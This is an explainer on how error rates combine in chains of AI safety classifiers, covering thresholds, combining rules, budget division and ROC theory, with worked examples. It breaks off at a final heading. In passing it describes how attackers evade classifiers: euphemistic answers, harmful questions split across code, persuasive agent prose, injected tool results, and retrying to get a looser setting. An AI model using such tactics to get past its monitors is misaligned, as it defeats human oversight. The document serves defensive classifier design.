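# Setting thresholds in chains of AI safety classifiers: how false blocks and misses combine

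## What a chain of safety classifiers is and how its errors are counted

A safety classifier is a program that examines an AI system's inputs or outputs and estimates whether they are harmful. Companies that offer chatbots and coding assistants use classifiers because training the main model to refuse dangerous requests does not stop every attempt to get around the refusal. Each classifier gives an item a score and flags the item if the score reaches a cut-off, called the threshold. A chain is two or more classifiers, called stages, whose outputs together determine whether the service blocks a request or an answer.

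A chain can block a harmless item, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose, or let a harmful one through. With a single detector, moving the threshold makes one of these errors less common and the other more common. In a chain, the effect of each threshold also depends on the other thresholds and on how the stages are connected.

Operators accept this complication partly because no detector is equally good at everything. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that its moderation model scores 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes detection quality over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect detector. LlamaFirewall, a security framework described in *guardscope* (2026), therefore combines a detector for jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat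 a model's safeguards) with a check on the agent's goal and a scanner for insecure code. Chains can also reduce computing costs. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its slow reasoning classifier assesses. A second detector may also catch what the first misses, though both can fail on the same input. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran a word-frequency classifier and a small neural network on the same jailbreaks and found that only 23% of their errors overlapped.

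### What a detector reads

The simplest detector checks the user's prompt before the model answers, and another may check the answer. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes an API call that returns separate results for the input and the output, each with an overall flag and a score for every category of harm.

Classifiers that check the prompt and the answer separately can miss attacks that show only when the two are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer about making hydrochloric acid that speaks only of "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". Nothing in the answer alone would lead a classifier to flag it. Other attackers scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program, so that no single piece of the prompt looked suspicious. The paper's remedy is an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt by itself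 and then checks the answer together with the prompt as the model writes it, a batch of tokens (word fragments) at a time.

When a classifier monitors an agent, an AI system that runs commands and edits files on its own, it judges the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier for the company's coding agent that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent is about to run. The engineers remove the agent's own prose so that a persuasive excuse cannot sway the verdict. They also remove tool results, because hostile instructions can enter the conversation through them.

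A probe is a small classifier that takes the main model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes a request. Because the model computes them anyway, the probe adds very little computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained such probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks.

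### From score to decision

When the detector is itself a language model, the score usually comes from the first word of its verdict. Guard models in the Llama Guard family begin their output with "safe" or "unsafe", and *TWGuard* (2026) recovers a score from the probability that the model gives to that first token. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, a paper about their own product, write the rule out in full:

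p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)]; flag the item if p(unsafe) ≥ τ

Here z_safe and z_unsafe are the raw values that the model assigns to the two words, and τ is the threshold. Suppose a borderline request gets z_unsafe = 1.0 and z_safe = 1.4. Its score is 2.72 / (4.06 + 2.72), or about 0.40. Wang and Li offer 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as standard settings for τ. The detector flags this request at 0.3 but not at 0.5 or 0.7.

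Guard models are often too badly calibrated for a score of 0.40 to mean a 40% chance that the request is harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports the expected calibration error of several guard models, which is roughly the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Over seven benchmarks, this error was 9.5 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 25.8 points for the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 3.0. A threshold of 0.5 therefore does not mean the same thing in two detectors, and an operator has to set each detector's threshold using labelled examples.

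### The two-by-two table

A hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. It has three detectors, each of which, at its present threshold, flags 2% of the harmless requests and misses 20% of the harmful ones. These are invented round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Working alone, each detector would sort a day's requests as follows.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
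|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 800 | 19,980 | 20,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 979,020 | 979,220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, here 0.1%. The false-block rate is the share of harmless items that the system blocks, here 19,980 out of 999,000, or 2%. For a single stage, it is the share of harmless items that the stage flags, whether or not the system then blocks them. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the system does not block, here 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. Recall is one minus the miss rate, here 80%.

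These quantities have several names. Statisticians use the terms false positive and false negative rates, or type I and type II errors. In medicine, recall is called "sensitivity" and one minus the false-block rate is called "specificity". *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a paper on a guardrail in commercial use, uses the terms "false-blocked" and "false-approved" rates.

Precision is the share of blocked items that are harmful, so it comes from a row of the table and not from a column. If the service blocked whatever this one detector flagged, precision would be 800 / 20,780, or 3.85%. About 25 of every 26 blocked requests would be harmless, even though the detector clears 98% of harmless requests. The textbook formula, as Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, give it, shows where the low figure comes from. With π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-block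 rate,

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F].

At a base rate of 0.1%, harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so 2% of the harmless requests is far more than 80% of the harmful ones. Precision therefore depends on the traffic as well as the detector. The main jailbreak collection of Majhi and colleagues is 55% harmful, and a detector with the same 2% false-block rate and 20% miss rate would have a precision of 98% on such a mixture. A precision figure from a benchmark is of little use to a live service unless the two base rates are close.

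The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a detector's output is for a harmful item than for a harmless one. It describes the detector's effect separately from the share of harmful items in the traffic. For a flag in the example, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.02 = 40. The odds that a request is harmful are 1 to 999 before the flag. The flag multiplies them by 40, giving 40 to 999, which is the same 3.85% probability.

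### The ROC curve

The 2% and 20% figures apply to one threshold setting. The effect of other settings can be illustrated with a toy detector that scores fifteen labelled requests. The five harmful requests score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.20. The ten harmless ones score 0.70, 0.50, 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01.

| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Recall | False-block rate |
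|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.75 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 10 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.40 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 10 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.18 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 10 | 100% | 40% |

Plotting recall against the false-block rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each point on the curve is called an operating point. The curve runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Hardt and Recht reserve the name for the curve showing the best recall that any rule could reach at each false-block rate. An actual detector's curve lies on or below that one.

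The choice of point depends on how serious each kind of error is. Some operators set a false-block budget, the highest false-block rate they will allow for the whole chain, and choose the point with the best recall within it. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted average of error rates, in which the false-block rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss rate. They gave much less weight to false blocks on harmless questions about computer security, which resemble attacks and which they were more willing to block by mistake.

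Setting a threshold to avoid all false blocks can cause many misses. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested this on the tool calls of AI agents, with 48 unauthorized actions matched to authorized ones. At thresholds that flagged none of the authorized actions, a scorer using a Llama model caught 12 of the 48 unauthorized actions, and one using a Gemma model caught 18. The percentages are rough because there were so few cases, but both scorers missed well over half of the unauthorized actions.

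Some detectors offer only one or two operating points instead of a full curve. When Kramár and colleagues prompted an ordinary Gemini model to judge requests, it returned only a decision, without a score, so it had a single operating point. Wang and Li describe a competing guard model, Qwen3Guard, as having two. Its strict mode treats "controversial" content as unsafe, and its loose mode treats it as safe. If a chain includes a detector like these, the operator has to make all fine adjustments at other stages.

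### Three ways to wire a chain

Under the block-on-any rule, the service blocks an item if at least one stage flags it. For example, a developer applies this rule by withholding an answer whenever OpenAI's moderation call flags either the prompt or the answer. Adding a stage without changing the existing thresholds can block more items, both harmful and harmless, but cannot unblock any.

Under the block-on-all rule, the service blocks an item only if every stage flags it. Chains in which a stage that uses little computation escalates items to a stricter check work this way. In Claude Code's auto mode, a fast filter outputs yes or no under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Whatever it flags goes to a second pass, which reasons step by step over the same material, and auto mode stops the action only if the second pass also flags it. A false flag from the filter adds only some computation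 and a short delay if the second pass clears it. Cunningham and colleagues note that in their own two-stage design, a first stage that escalates instead of refusing can flag a larger share of traffic without driving up refusals. However, the second stage does not examine items that the first stage passes.

The remaining design gives the first stage two cut-offs. It passes items with low scores, blocks items with high scores, and sends the rest to a second stage for a decision. Majhi and colleagues' GuardChain puts the cut-offs at 0.35 and 0.65 by default, equally far from 0.5. Kramár and colleagues put a probe in front of a Gemini model and also tried cut-offs that need not be symmetrical. Both designs depend on the first stage being reliable when its score is extreme, because the second stage never receives those items and so cannot correct errors on them.

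The rules give different results when the detectors disagree. In the table below, both detectors have a threshold of 0.5, except in the two-cut-off design, where the first detector has GuardChain's pair of cut-offs.

| First score | Second score | Block-on-any | Block-on-all | Two cut-offs |
|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.80 | block | pass | pass (first stage decides) |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | block | pass | block (second stage decides) |
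| 0.60 | 0.20 | block | pass | pass (second stage decides) |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | block | pass | block (first stage decides) |

The two simpler rules are special cases of the two-cut-off design. If the upper cut-off is above every possible score, the first stage never blocks anything by itself and the chain becomes block-on-all. If the lower cut-off is below every possible score, the first stage never passes anything by itself and the chain becomes block-on-any. Medicine has long used all three rules. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) lists them as "believe the positive", "believe the negative" and "believe the extreme".

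The phrase "in series" describes the order in which the stages run, not the rule for combining their verdicts. Some authors use it for the rule, however. In *Disease Progression and Serological Assay Performance in Heritage Breed Pigs*, a study of tests for a bacterial infection, "in series" means that both tests must be positive and "in parallel" means that one is enough. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) treats order and rule separately. Either rule can run in series or in parallel with the same error rates, because it combines the same verdicts in both cases.

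Running the stages in series saves work, and the formulas from Böttcher and colleagues give the amount. If two detectors from the running example both check every request, they make 2,000,000 checks a day. In series under block-on-all, the second detector checks only the 20,780 requests that the first has flagged, so the total falls to 1,020,780. Under block-on-any, it must check the 979,220 that the first has not flagged, so the total barely falls, to 1,979,220. Items that need both stages take longer in series, which is why Böttcher and colleagues still see a case for running slow tests in parallel.

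## Theory: how error rates combine when detectors err independently

A chain's error rates depend on the combining rule, each detector's own error rates, and how often the detectors err on the same items. An operator can usually find or measure each detector's error rates, but data on shared errors is harder to get. The simplest calculation assumes that the detectors share no more errors than they would by chance.

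This assumption, called conditional independence, means that among harmful items, an error by one detector doesn't change the probability that another errs, and the same holds separately among harmless items. Across all traffic, the detectors' verdicts can still be correlated, but only because each depends on whether the request is harmful. In the running example, each detector flags 2.08% of all requests, but 5.0% of the requests that another detector has already flagged. The rate is higher because 3.85% of those already flagged requests are harmful, and the detector flags 80% of the harmful ones and 2% of the rest.

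Böttcher and colleagues note that the assumption of independent errors is common in medicine, partly because test manufacturers do not usually report how the errors of different tests are related. Fanshawe and colleagues call it a strong assumption, and it can fail badly for AI detectors. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the agent actions that should have been blocked, and that 5.2% of these actions were missed by both. If their errors were independent, both would have missed only 1.1%. The formulas that follow are a baseline for judging a real chain.

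### The product formulas

Let aᵢ be the share of harmless items stage i flags, and bᵢ the share of harmful items it fails to flag. For a chain of k stages, let A be the false-block rate of the whole chain and B its miss rate.

Under the block-on-any rule, a harmful request gets through only if every stage misses it. One detector in the running example misses 200 of the 1,000 harmful requests. By independence, another detector misses 20% of those 200, just as it misses 20% of harmful requests in general, which leaves 40. The remaining detector misses 20% of the 40, which leaves 8. A harmless request also has to get past every stage, and each stage passes 98% of them. So 999,000 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 940,250 harmless requests, get through, and the chain blocks the other 58,750 or so. In general,

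B = b₁ × b₂ × … × bₖ

A = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₖ).

When the aᵢ are small, A is slightly less than their sum. Here the sum is 6% and A is 5.88%.

Under the block-on-all rule the roles swap. The chain blocks a harmless request only if every stage wrongly flags it, and it catches a harmful one only if every stage catches it:

A = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₖ

B = 1 − (1 − b₁) × (1 − b₂) × … × (1 − bₖ).

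The same three detectors now wrongly block about 8 harmless requests a day, but they miss 488 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Böttcher and colleagues derive these formulas for any number of tests. They also analyze a majority rule, which blocks an item when more than half of the tests flag it. With three detectors, the majority rule catches a harmful request with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896.

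| Rule | Harmless blocked | False-block rate | Harmful missed | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One detector | 19,980 | 2% | 200 | 20% | 3.85% |
| Block-on-any, three detectors | 58,749 | 5.88% | 8 | 0.8% | 1.66% |
| Majority, two of three | 1,183 | 0.118% | 104 | 10.4% | 43.1% |
| Block-on-all, three detectors | 8 | 0.0008% | 488 | 48.8% | 98.5% |

The majority rule produces fewer false blocks and fewer misses than the single detector. Each of the other two chains reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

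Under block-on-any, each added detector also catches fewer harmful requests per false block than the one before. A single detector blocks 25 harmless requests for every harmful one it catches. A second detector catches another 160 harmful requests and wrongly blocks another 19,580 harmless ones, or 122 for each extra catch. A third catches 32 more and wrongly blocks 19,189 more, or 600 for each extra catch. The ratio worsens because each detector adds almost as many false blocks as the one before, while the number of harmful requests left to catch falls by a factor of five each time.

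### The claim that five 90% guards are 59% correct

Under block-on-any, one correct guard is enough to stop a harmful item. Articles for engineers often give a misleading version of this arithmetic, in which every guard must be right. For example, tianpan.co's *LLM Guardrails in Production* states that five guardrails that are each 90% accurate make a system that is 59% correct overall. That figure is 0.9⁵, the probability that five independent guards are all right about the same item.

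Another problem is that accuracy combines the two error rates into one number. On a test set that is half harmful, guards can all be 90% accurate but have quite different rates of false blocks and misses. The table shows what happens when five identical guards of each kind err independently under block-on-any.

| Each guard wrongly flags | Each guard misses | Chain's false-block rate | Chain's miss rate | Chain's accuracy |
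|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 20% | 0% | 0.03% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 10% | 41.0% | 0.001% | 79.5% |
| 20% | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 66.4% |

So 59% is the share of harmless items that such a chain lets through, and only when each guard's false-block rate is 10%. With guards like that, a service whose traffic is nearly all harmless would decide about 59% of its requests correctly. The warning about false blocks is sound, but calling the figure "correctness" obscures that the same chain would miss only one harmful item in 100,000. Under block-on-all, the same guards would wrongly block one harmless item in 100,000 and miss 41% of the harmful ones.

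Others state the calculation more carefully. *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide by Bhavsar on the website of the software company Splunk, describes the result as a 41% block rate for legitimate traffic. Confident AI's *LLM Guardrails for Data Leakage, Prompt Injection, and More* describes it as a false positive 40% of the time, in a system that writes a new answer whenever any guard raises a flag, so a false flag causes a delay. Both still take "90% accurate" to mean a false-block rate of 10%. Another article titled *LLM Guardrails in Production*, on tianpan.co, avoids this mistake by starting from a false positive rate of 2% for each of five independent checks. It concludes that the chance of blocking a legitimate request climbs toward 10%. The exact figure is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%.

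### Ten weak stages in a row

The classic block-on-all chain comes from computer vision. The face detector in *Robust Real-time Object Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2001) had to examine an enormous number of small windows in each photograph, almost none of which contained a face. Viola and Jones arranged its classifiers in what they called a cascade. A simple classifier examines every window and discards those that are clearly not faces, a slightly more complex one examines the rest, and so on. The program reports a face only if every stage agrees.

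Their worked example has ten stages, each of which keeps 99% of the faces and wrongly keeps 30% of the other windows. A single stage with that false positive rate would be useless alone, but the whole cascade detects 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the faces and wrongly accepts only 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0006%, of the other windows. One of their test sets held 75 million windows and 507 faces. At these rates, a cascade would find about 459 of the faces and report about 443 false ones. Nearly half of its detections would be wrong, even with such a low false positive rate, because so few of the windows contain faces.

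Recall is the weak point of such a chain. If each stage kept 95% of faces instead of 99%, ten stages would keep only 60%. Viola and Jones therefore lowered the thresholds of the early stages until almost no faces were lost, and accepted many false positives in return. Their first stage used only two image features, yet they could set its threshold to keep every face in a validation set while passing 40% of non-faces.

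The cascade was designed for speed. If each stage passes 30% of the non-faces, a non-face window goes through about 1.4 stages on average (1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + …) instead of ten. Viola and Jones found that a cascade of ten 20-feature classifiers was about as accurate as a single 200-feature classifier and nearly ten times faster.

Viola and Jones use product formulas that look the same as the ones above, but they define a stage's detection and false positive rates as its rates on the examples that reach it. With that definition, the multiplication is exact whether or not the stages err independently. If 30% of non-faces pass one stage and 30% of those pass the next, then 9% pass both. Independence is necessary only when someone measures each detector on all items and multiplies the results.

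The difference matters to anyone who builds a chain from published figures. Suppose two stages each wrongly flag 2% of harmless requests, but the second wrongly flags 10% of the harmless requests that the first has flagged. Multiplying the general rates gives a false-block rate of 0.04% for the pair, or 400 requests a day in the running example. The true rate is 0.2%, or 1,998 requests. Viola and Jones expected this kind of effect because the windows that survive the early stages are harder than typical ones, which gives a later classifier a higher false positive rate at the same detection rate. They compensated by giving later stages more features, up to 200 each.

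### Dividing a false-block budget equally

The comparisons so far left every threshold where it was. An operator with a false-block budget faces a different problem, because adding a detector under block-on-any means tightening the ones already there. To use exactly a budget of A, the stages must satisfy (1 − a₁) × … × (1 − aₖ) = 1 − A. If all of them get the same share,

a = 1 − (1 − A)^(1/k).

Bhavsar advises keeping the cumulative false positive rate below 2%. With five guards, each may flag at most 1 − 0.98^(1/5), or 0.403%, of harmless requests, about one twenty-fifth of the 10% in the popular calculation. Dividing 2% by five gives 0.4%, which is almost the same and slightly stricter. Statisticians call the exact formula the Šidák correction and the division the Bonferroni correction.

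Under block-on-all, an equal share is A^(1/k), which is much larger. Five stages with a joint budget of 2% may each flag 45.7% of harmless items. Viola and Jones's procedure for building a cascade uses equal shares. The user sets the same maximum false positive rate and minimum detection rate for every stage, and the program adds stages until the cascade meets its overall target.

### The best division under block-on-any

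Equal shares are easy to compute, but they don't account for the quality of the detectors. A stage that gains a lot of recall from a slightly lower threshold should get more of the budget than one that gains little.

Each stage has its own ROC curve, so its miss rate bᵢ is a function of the false-block rate aᵢ that it is allowed. The task is to make b₁ × … × bₖ as small as possible while (1 − a₁) × … × (1 − aₖ) stays equal to 1 − A. Taking logarithms turns both products into sums. The method of Lagrange multipliers, the standard way to optimise under a constraint, then subtracts from the quantity to be minimised a multiple λ of the constraint:

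L = Σ ln bᵢ(aᵢ) − λ [Σ ln(1 − aᵢ) − ln(1 − A)].

At the best division, a small change in any aᵢ leaves L unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to aᵢ to zero gives bᵢ′/bᵢ + λ/(1 − aᵢ) = 0, where bᵢ′ is the slope of the miss rate. The slope is negative, because a stage that may flag more harmless items misses fewer harmful ones. Rearranged, the condition is

(1 − aᵢ) × (−bᵢ′) / bᵢ = λ for every stage.

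The fall in a stage's miss rate per unit of false-block rate, divided by the miss rate bᵢ and multiplied by 1 − aᵢ, must be the same at all stages. The factor 1 − aᵢ is close to 1 for any reasonable budget, so it has little effect. The division by bᵢ matters much more because the miss rates multiply. Halving any one of them halves the miss rate of the chain, so the proportional fall at each stage is what counts. If one stage offers a larger proportional fall than another for the same small amount of budget, the operator should move budget to it until the two falls are equal.

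An example with two idealised detectors shows the size of this benefit. Each detector's scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Its scores for harmful requests have the same spread, but their mean is higher by 3 for the stronger detector and by 2 for the weaker one. The budget A is 1%.

With equal shares, each detector may flag 0.501% of harmless requests, which puts both thresholds 2.575 standard deviations above the harmless mean. The stronger detector's threshold is 0.425 below its harmful mean, so it misses 33.5% of harmful requests. The weaker detector's threshold is 0.575 above its harmful mean, so it misses 71.7%. Together they miss 24.1%, the product of the two miss rates.

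For these normal scores, the fall in b per unit of a is the height of the harmful curve at the threshold divided by the height of the harmless one. If the threshold is t and the harmful mean is m above the harmless mean, this ratio is exp(mt − m²/2). At the equal division, the quantity in the Lagrange condition is about 75 for the stronger detector and 32 for the weaker. An extra hundredth of a percentage point of false blocks would therefore cut the stronger detector's misses by about 0.75% of their number, but the weaker detector's by only 0.32%. Moving budget to the stronger detector makes the two values equal, at about 54, when it is allowed 0.81% false blocks and the weaker one 0.19%.

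| Division of the 1% budget | Thresholds (stronger, weaker) | Stronger detector misses | Weaker detector misses | Chain misses |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All to the stronger detector | 2.326, none | 25.0% | 100% | 25.0% |
| Equal shares | 2.575, 2.575 | 33.5% | 71.7% | 24.1% |
| Best division, 0.81% and 0.19% | 2.404, 2.893 | 27.6% | 81.4% | 22.4% |
| All to the weaker detector | none, 2.326 | 100% | 62.8% | 62.8% |

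The gains are modest. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the stronger detector alone misses 250, the chain with equal shares misses 241, and the chain with the best division misses 224. Setting a single threshold on a suitably weighted sum of the two scores would do better than any of these.

The miss rate also changes little near the optimum. Rounding the false-block rates to 0.8% for the stronger detector and 0.2% for the weaker one gives a miss rate of 22.5%. With the same total, the miss rate stays at or below 22.7% as long as the stronger detector's false-block rate is between 0.7% and 0.9%, so an operator who knows the two ROC curves only roughly can still get most of the benefit.

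Equal shares of the false-block budget can substantially increase misses when the detectors are very unequal. If the weaker detector's harmful mean is only 1 above the harmless mean, an equal division misses 31.6% of harmful requests, compared with 25.0% for the stronger detector alone. The Lagrange condition would give the weaker detector less than a thousandth of a percentage point. With normal scores, this share is never zero, because the ratio of the harmful curve to the harmless curve grows without limit as the threshold rises, so a small enough share always reduces misses. With real detectors, some harmless requests may get the highest possible score, and then the best share for a weak detector can be zero.

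### The best division under block-on-all

With the same two detectors and the same 1% budget, block-on-all lets each detector flag 10% of harmless requests if the shares are equal. The stronger detector then misses 4.3% of harmful requests and the weaker one 23.6%. The chain misses 26.9%, more than the stronger detector would miss alone with the same 1% budget.

The Lagrange condition changes slightly here because the aᵢ and the recalls now multiply. At the best division, a given proportional rise in the false-flag rate produces the same proportional rise in recall at every stage. With equal shares, a 1% rise in the false-flag rate, from 10% to 10.1%, raises the weaker detector's recall by 0.23% of its value and the stronger detector's by only 0.05%, so the weaker detector should get the looser threshold. Both gains equal 0.11% when the weaker detector flags about 34.5% of harmless requests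 and the stronger one about 2.9%. The chain then misses 18.2%.

In this example, choosing the best thresholds therefore matters much more under block-on-all, where it lowers the miss rate by nearly nine percentage points, than under block-on-any, where it lowers it by less than two. It also makes block-on-all the better rule, whereas block-on-any is better at equal shares. Other detectors can give a different ranking. For example, two detectors might each catch half of the harmful requests without any false flags and only be able to guess about the rest. If no false blocks are allowed, block-on-any then misses 25% of harmful requests and block-on-all misses at least 50%.

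### Finding the thresholds in practice

With two detectors, the budget and one threshold determine the other, so an operator can try a few hundred values and keep the best without using calculus. For k detectors, the search has k − 1 dimensions. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, reviewed the same problem for networks of radar and other sensors that each send a verdict to a central unit. They proved that, under independence, each sensor should apply a threshold to its likelihood ratio, but described finding the thresholds as quite difficult. They also warned that the Lagrange method can give a wrong answer when the chain's ROC curve has a dent in it, though they considered it usable where the curve has the right shape, as when setting thresholds for a fixed combining rule. Even then, the Lagrange condition only identifies candidate thresholds,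 and an operator should compare them with each other and with leaving a detector out.

Viola and Jones wanted to choose the number of stages, the size of each stage and all the thresholds to minimise computation, but they called finding that optimum "a tremendously difficult problem" and did not attempt it. Luo (2005), in *Optimization Design of Cascaded Classifiers*, took the stages as given and adjusted only their thresholds, jointly. One of the two algorithms Luo tried on the Viola-Jones face detector greatly improved its performance.

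Luo's patent *Classifier Performance* (2008) describes such a search. The program starts from the thresholds that training produced and loosens one stage at a time by a small step, each time picking the stage that gains the chain the most correct detections per added false positive. When it tightens the chain, it picks the stage that loses the fewest detections per false positive removed. A general-purpose optimiser then refines the result, for instance by minimising log f − h log d, where f is the chain's false positive rate, d its detection rate and h a weight that the designer chooses. If the stages err independently, this expression splits into one term per stage, and its minimum satisfies the block-on-all condition above. Different values of h give different points on the chain's ROC curve.

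Le and Jones (2017) point out in *Feature-Sharing in Cascade Detection Systems with Multiple Applications* that Luo's 2005 method assumes the stages are independent and finds thresholds that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small change improves them although a large one might. Their method finds the global optimum without assuming independence, but it requires a probability model of the scores at every stage, which the designer has to estimate from data. The greedy steps in Luo's patent can avoid the independence assumption more simply, because the program can count detections and false positives for the whole cascade on a labelled set. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a comparable search for medical tests. Their search requires knowing how each test performs given the results of the earlier ones.

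A detector with a single operating point has no slope, so the Lagrange condition does not apply to it. Under block-on-any, its false-block rate is fixed, and the other stages must fit within the rest of the budget. If it flags 0.6% of harmless requests and the budget is 1%, the other stages together may flag 1 − 0.99/0.994, or about 0.40%. A detector that flags 2% exceeds the budget on its own, so it cannot be part of that chain. It could still be used under block-on-all, where pairing it with a detector that wrongly flags up to half of harmless requests would keep the pair within the budget.

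## Theory: the ROC curve of a whole chain and the best possible rule

A chain of two detectors has two thresholds, and each pair of settings gives the chain one false-block rate and one recall. Plotting the results for all pairs produces a cloud of points, not a single curve. In the example with a stronger and a weaker detector, whose harmful scores average 3 and 2 standard deviations above their harmless ones, many pairs give a false-block rate of exactly 1% under block-on-any. Their recall ranges from 37.2%, when the whole 1% is allotted to the weaker detector, to 77.6%, when it is divided between the two detectors in the best way.

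An operator has no reason to use any of these pairs except the one with the highest recall, so the chain's ROC curve is the upper edge of the cloud. It shows the highest recall that any pair of thresholds reaches at each false-block rate. If the operator can also choose the combining rule, the curve becomes the upper edge of all the rules' clouds combined. Recall at a 1% false-block rate then rises to at least 81.8%, the recall of the best block-on-all chain.

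### Mixing two settings at random

Some systems can reach only a few points on the ROC curve. The toy detector with fifteen labelled requests has a recall of 40% at a false-block rate of 0% and 60% at 10%, but no threshold gives it a false-block rate of 5%. Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, fill such gaps by having the system flip a weighted coin for each item to choose between two settings. With a fair coin to choose between these two settings, the toy detector would have a false-block rate of 5% and a recall of 50%.

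If two settings have false-block rates F₁ and F₂, an operator can get any rate F between them by using the second setting with probability (F − F₁)/(F₂ − F₁) and the first otherwise. The resulting false-block rate and recall give a point on the straight line between the two settings' points. By mixing settings this way, an operator can reach any point on the convex hull, the outline a string would make if stretched over the top of the cloud of points. Provost and Fawcett prove that only settings on this hull can have the lowest expected cost, whatever the base rate and error costs.

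In a chain that randomises between two settings, all stages have to use the same coin flip. *Decentralized Detection* (Tsitsiklis, 1993) distinguishes this from letting each detector flip its own coin, which would sometimes combine one detector's threshold from the first setting with another's from the second. Randomising also lets an attacker resend a blocked request in the hope of getting the looser setting, unless the service computes the coin flip from the text of the request.

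Mixing helps only where the curve has gaps or dents. On a smooth ROC curve that flattens as it rises, the straight line between two points runs below the curve. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2019) warn that this can distort comparisons between doctors and diagnostic software. If each doctor works at a different point on the software's curve, the point plotted from their pooled error rates lies below the curve, even though every doctor uses the evidence as well as the software does.

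The same would happen at a company whose teams set different thresholds for one detector. Suppose the stronger detector runs at a false-block rate of 0.1% on half of the traffic and 1.9% on the other half. The average false-block rate is 1%, but the detector misses 53.6% of harmful requests in the first half and 17.7% in the second, or 35.7% overall. With a single threshold set for a 1% false-block rate, it would miss 25.0%.

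### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

The upper edge of the cloud shows the best that separate thresholds can do, but a different kind of rule might do better. The Neyman-Pearson lemma (1933) identifies the best rule of any kind.

Let x be everything that the rule uses about an item, such as its text, a pair of scores or a list of flags. Let p₁(x) be the probability of x among harmful items and p₀(x) its probability among harmless ones, so that L(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x) is the likelihood ratio. According to the lemma, no rule with a false-block rate of at most α has a higher recall than the following one:

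block the item if L(x) > η, and pass it if L(x) < η,

where the operator sets the cut-off η so that the false-block rate is exactly α. If many items have a ratio of exactly η, the rule blocks a random share of them to use up the budget.

In outline, Hardt and Recht prove the lemma by giving every rule a rating equal to its recall minus η times its false-block rate. Blocking the items with a particular x adds p₁(x) to the recall and p₀(x) to the false-block rate, so it changes the rating by p₁(x) − ηp₀(x). This is positive when L(x) > η and negative when L(x) < η. The rule above blocks every item that raises the rating and none that lowers it, so no other rule has a higher rating.

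Let R* be the recall of this rule, and take any other rule with recall R and a false-block rate F of at most α. The other rule's rating is no higher, so R − ηF ≤ R* − ηα, which rearranges to R ≤ R* − η(α − F). Since F ≤ α, R cannot be greater than R*.

The rule depends only on how the likelihood ratio ranks the items. A threshold on a single detector's score is therefore optimal if a higher score always means a higher ratio. Medlock and Oppenheim (2020), in *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests*, prove that an operator can check this from the ROC curve alone. For a continuous score, a threshold uses the score as well as possible if the curve gets steadily less steep from left to right. If the curve has a dent, where it gets steeper again, some lower scores are stronger evidence of harm than some higher ones. The table gives an invented example.

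| Score | Share of harmful items | Share of harmless items | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 to 1 | 40% | 1% | 40 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 35% | 4% | 8.75 |
| Below 0.6 | 20% | 90% | 0.22 |

A threshold of 0.9 catches 40% of the harmful items with 1% false blocks, and a threshold of 0.6 catches 80% with 10%. If 5% false blocks are allowed, choosing between these thresholds at random, with the right weights, catches 57.8%. Medlock and Oppenheim instead block the score ranges with the highest likelihood ratios, even if they are not next to each other. Blocking scores above 0.9 and between 0.6 and 0.8, but passing those between 0.8 and 0.9, catches 75% with the same 5% false blocks. Before using such a rule, an operator would want to know why the detector gives so many harmless items a score between 0.8 and 0.9.

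### The best rule for yes-or-no detectors

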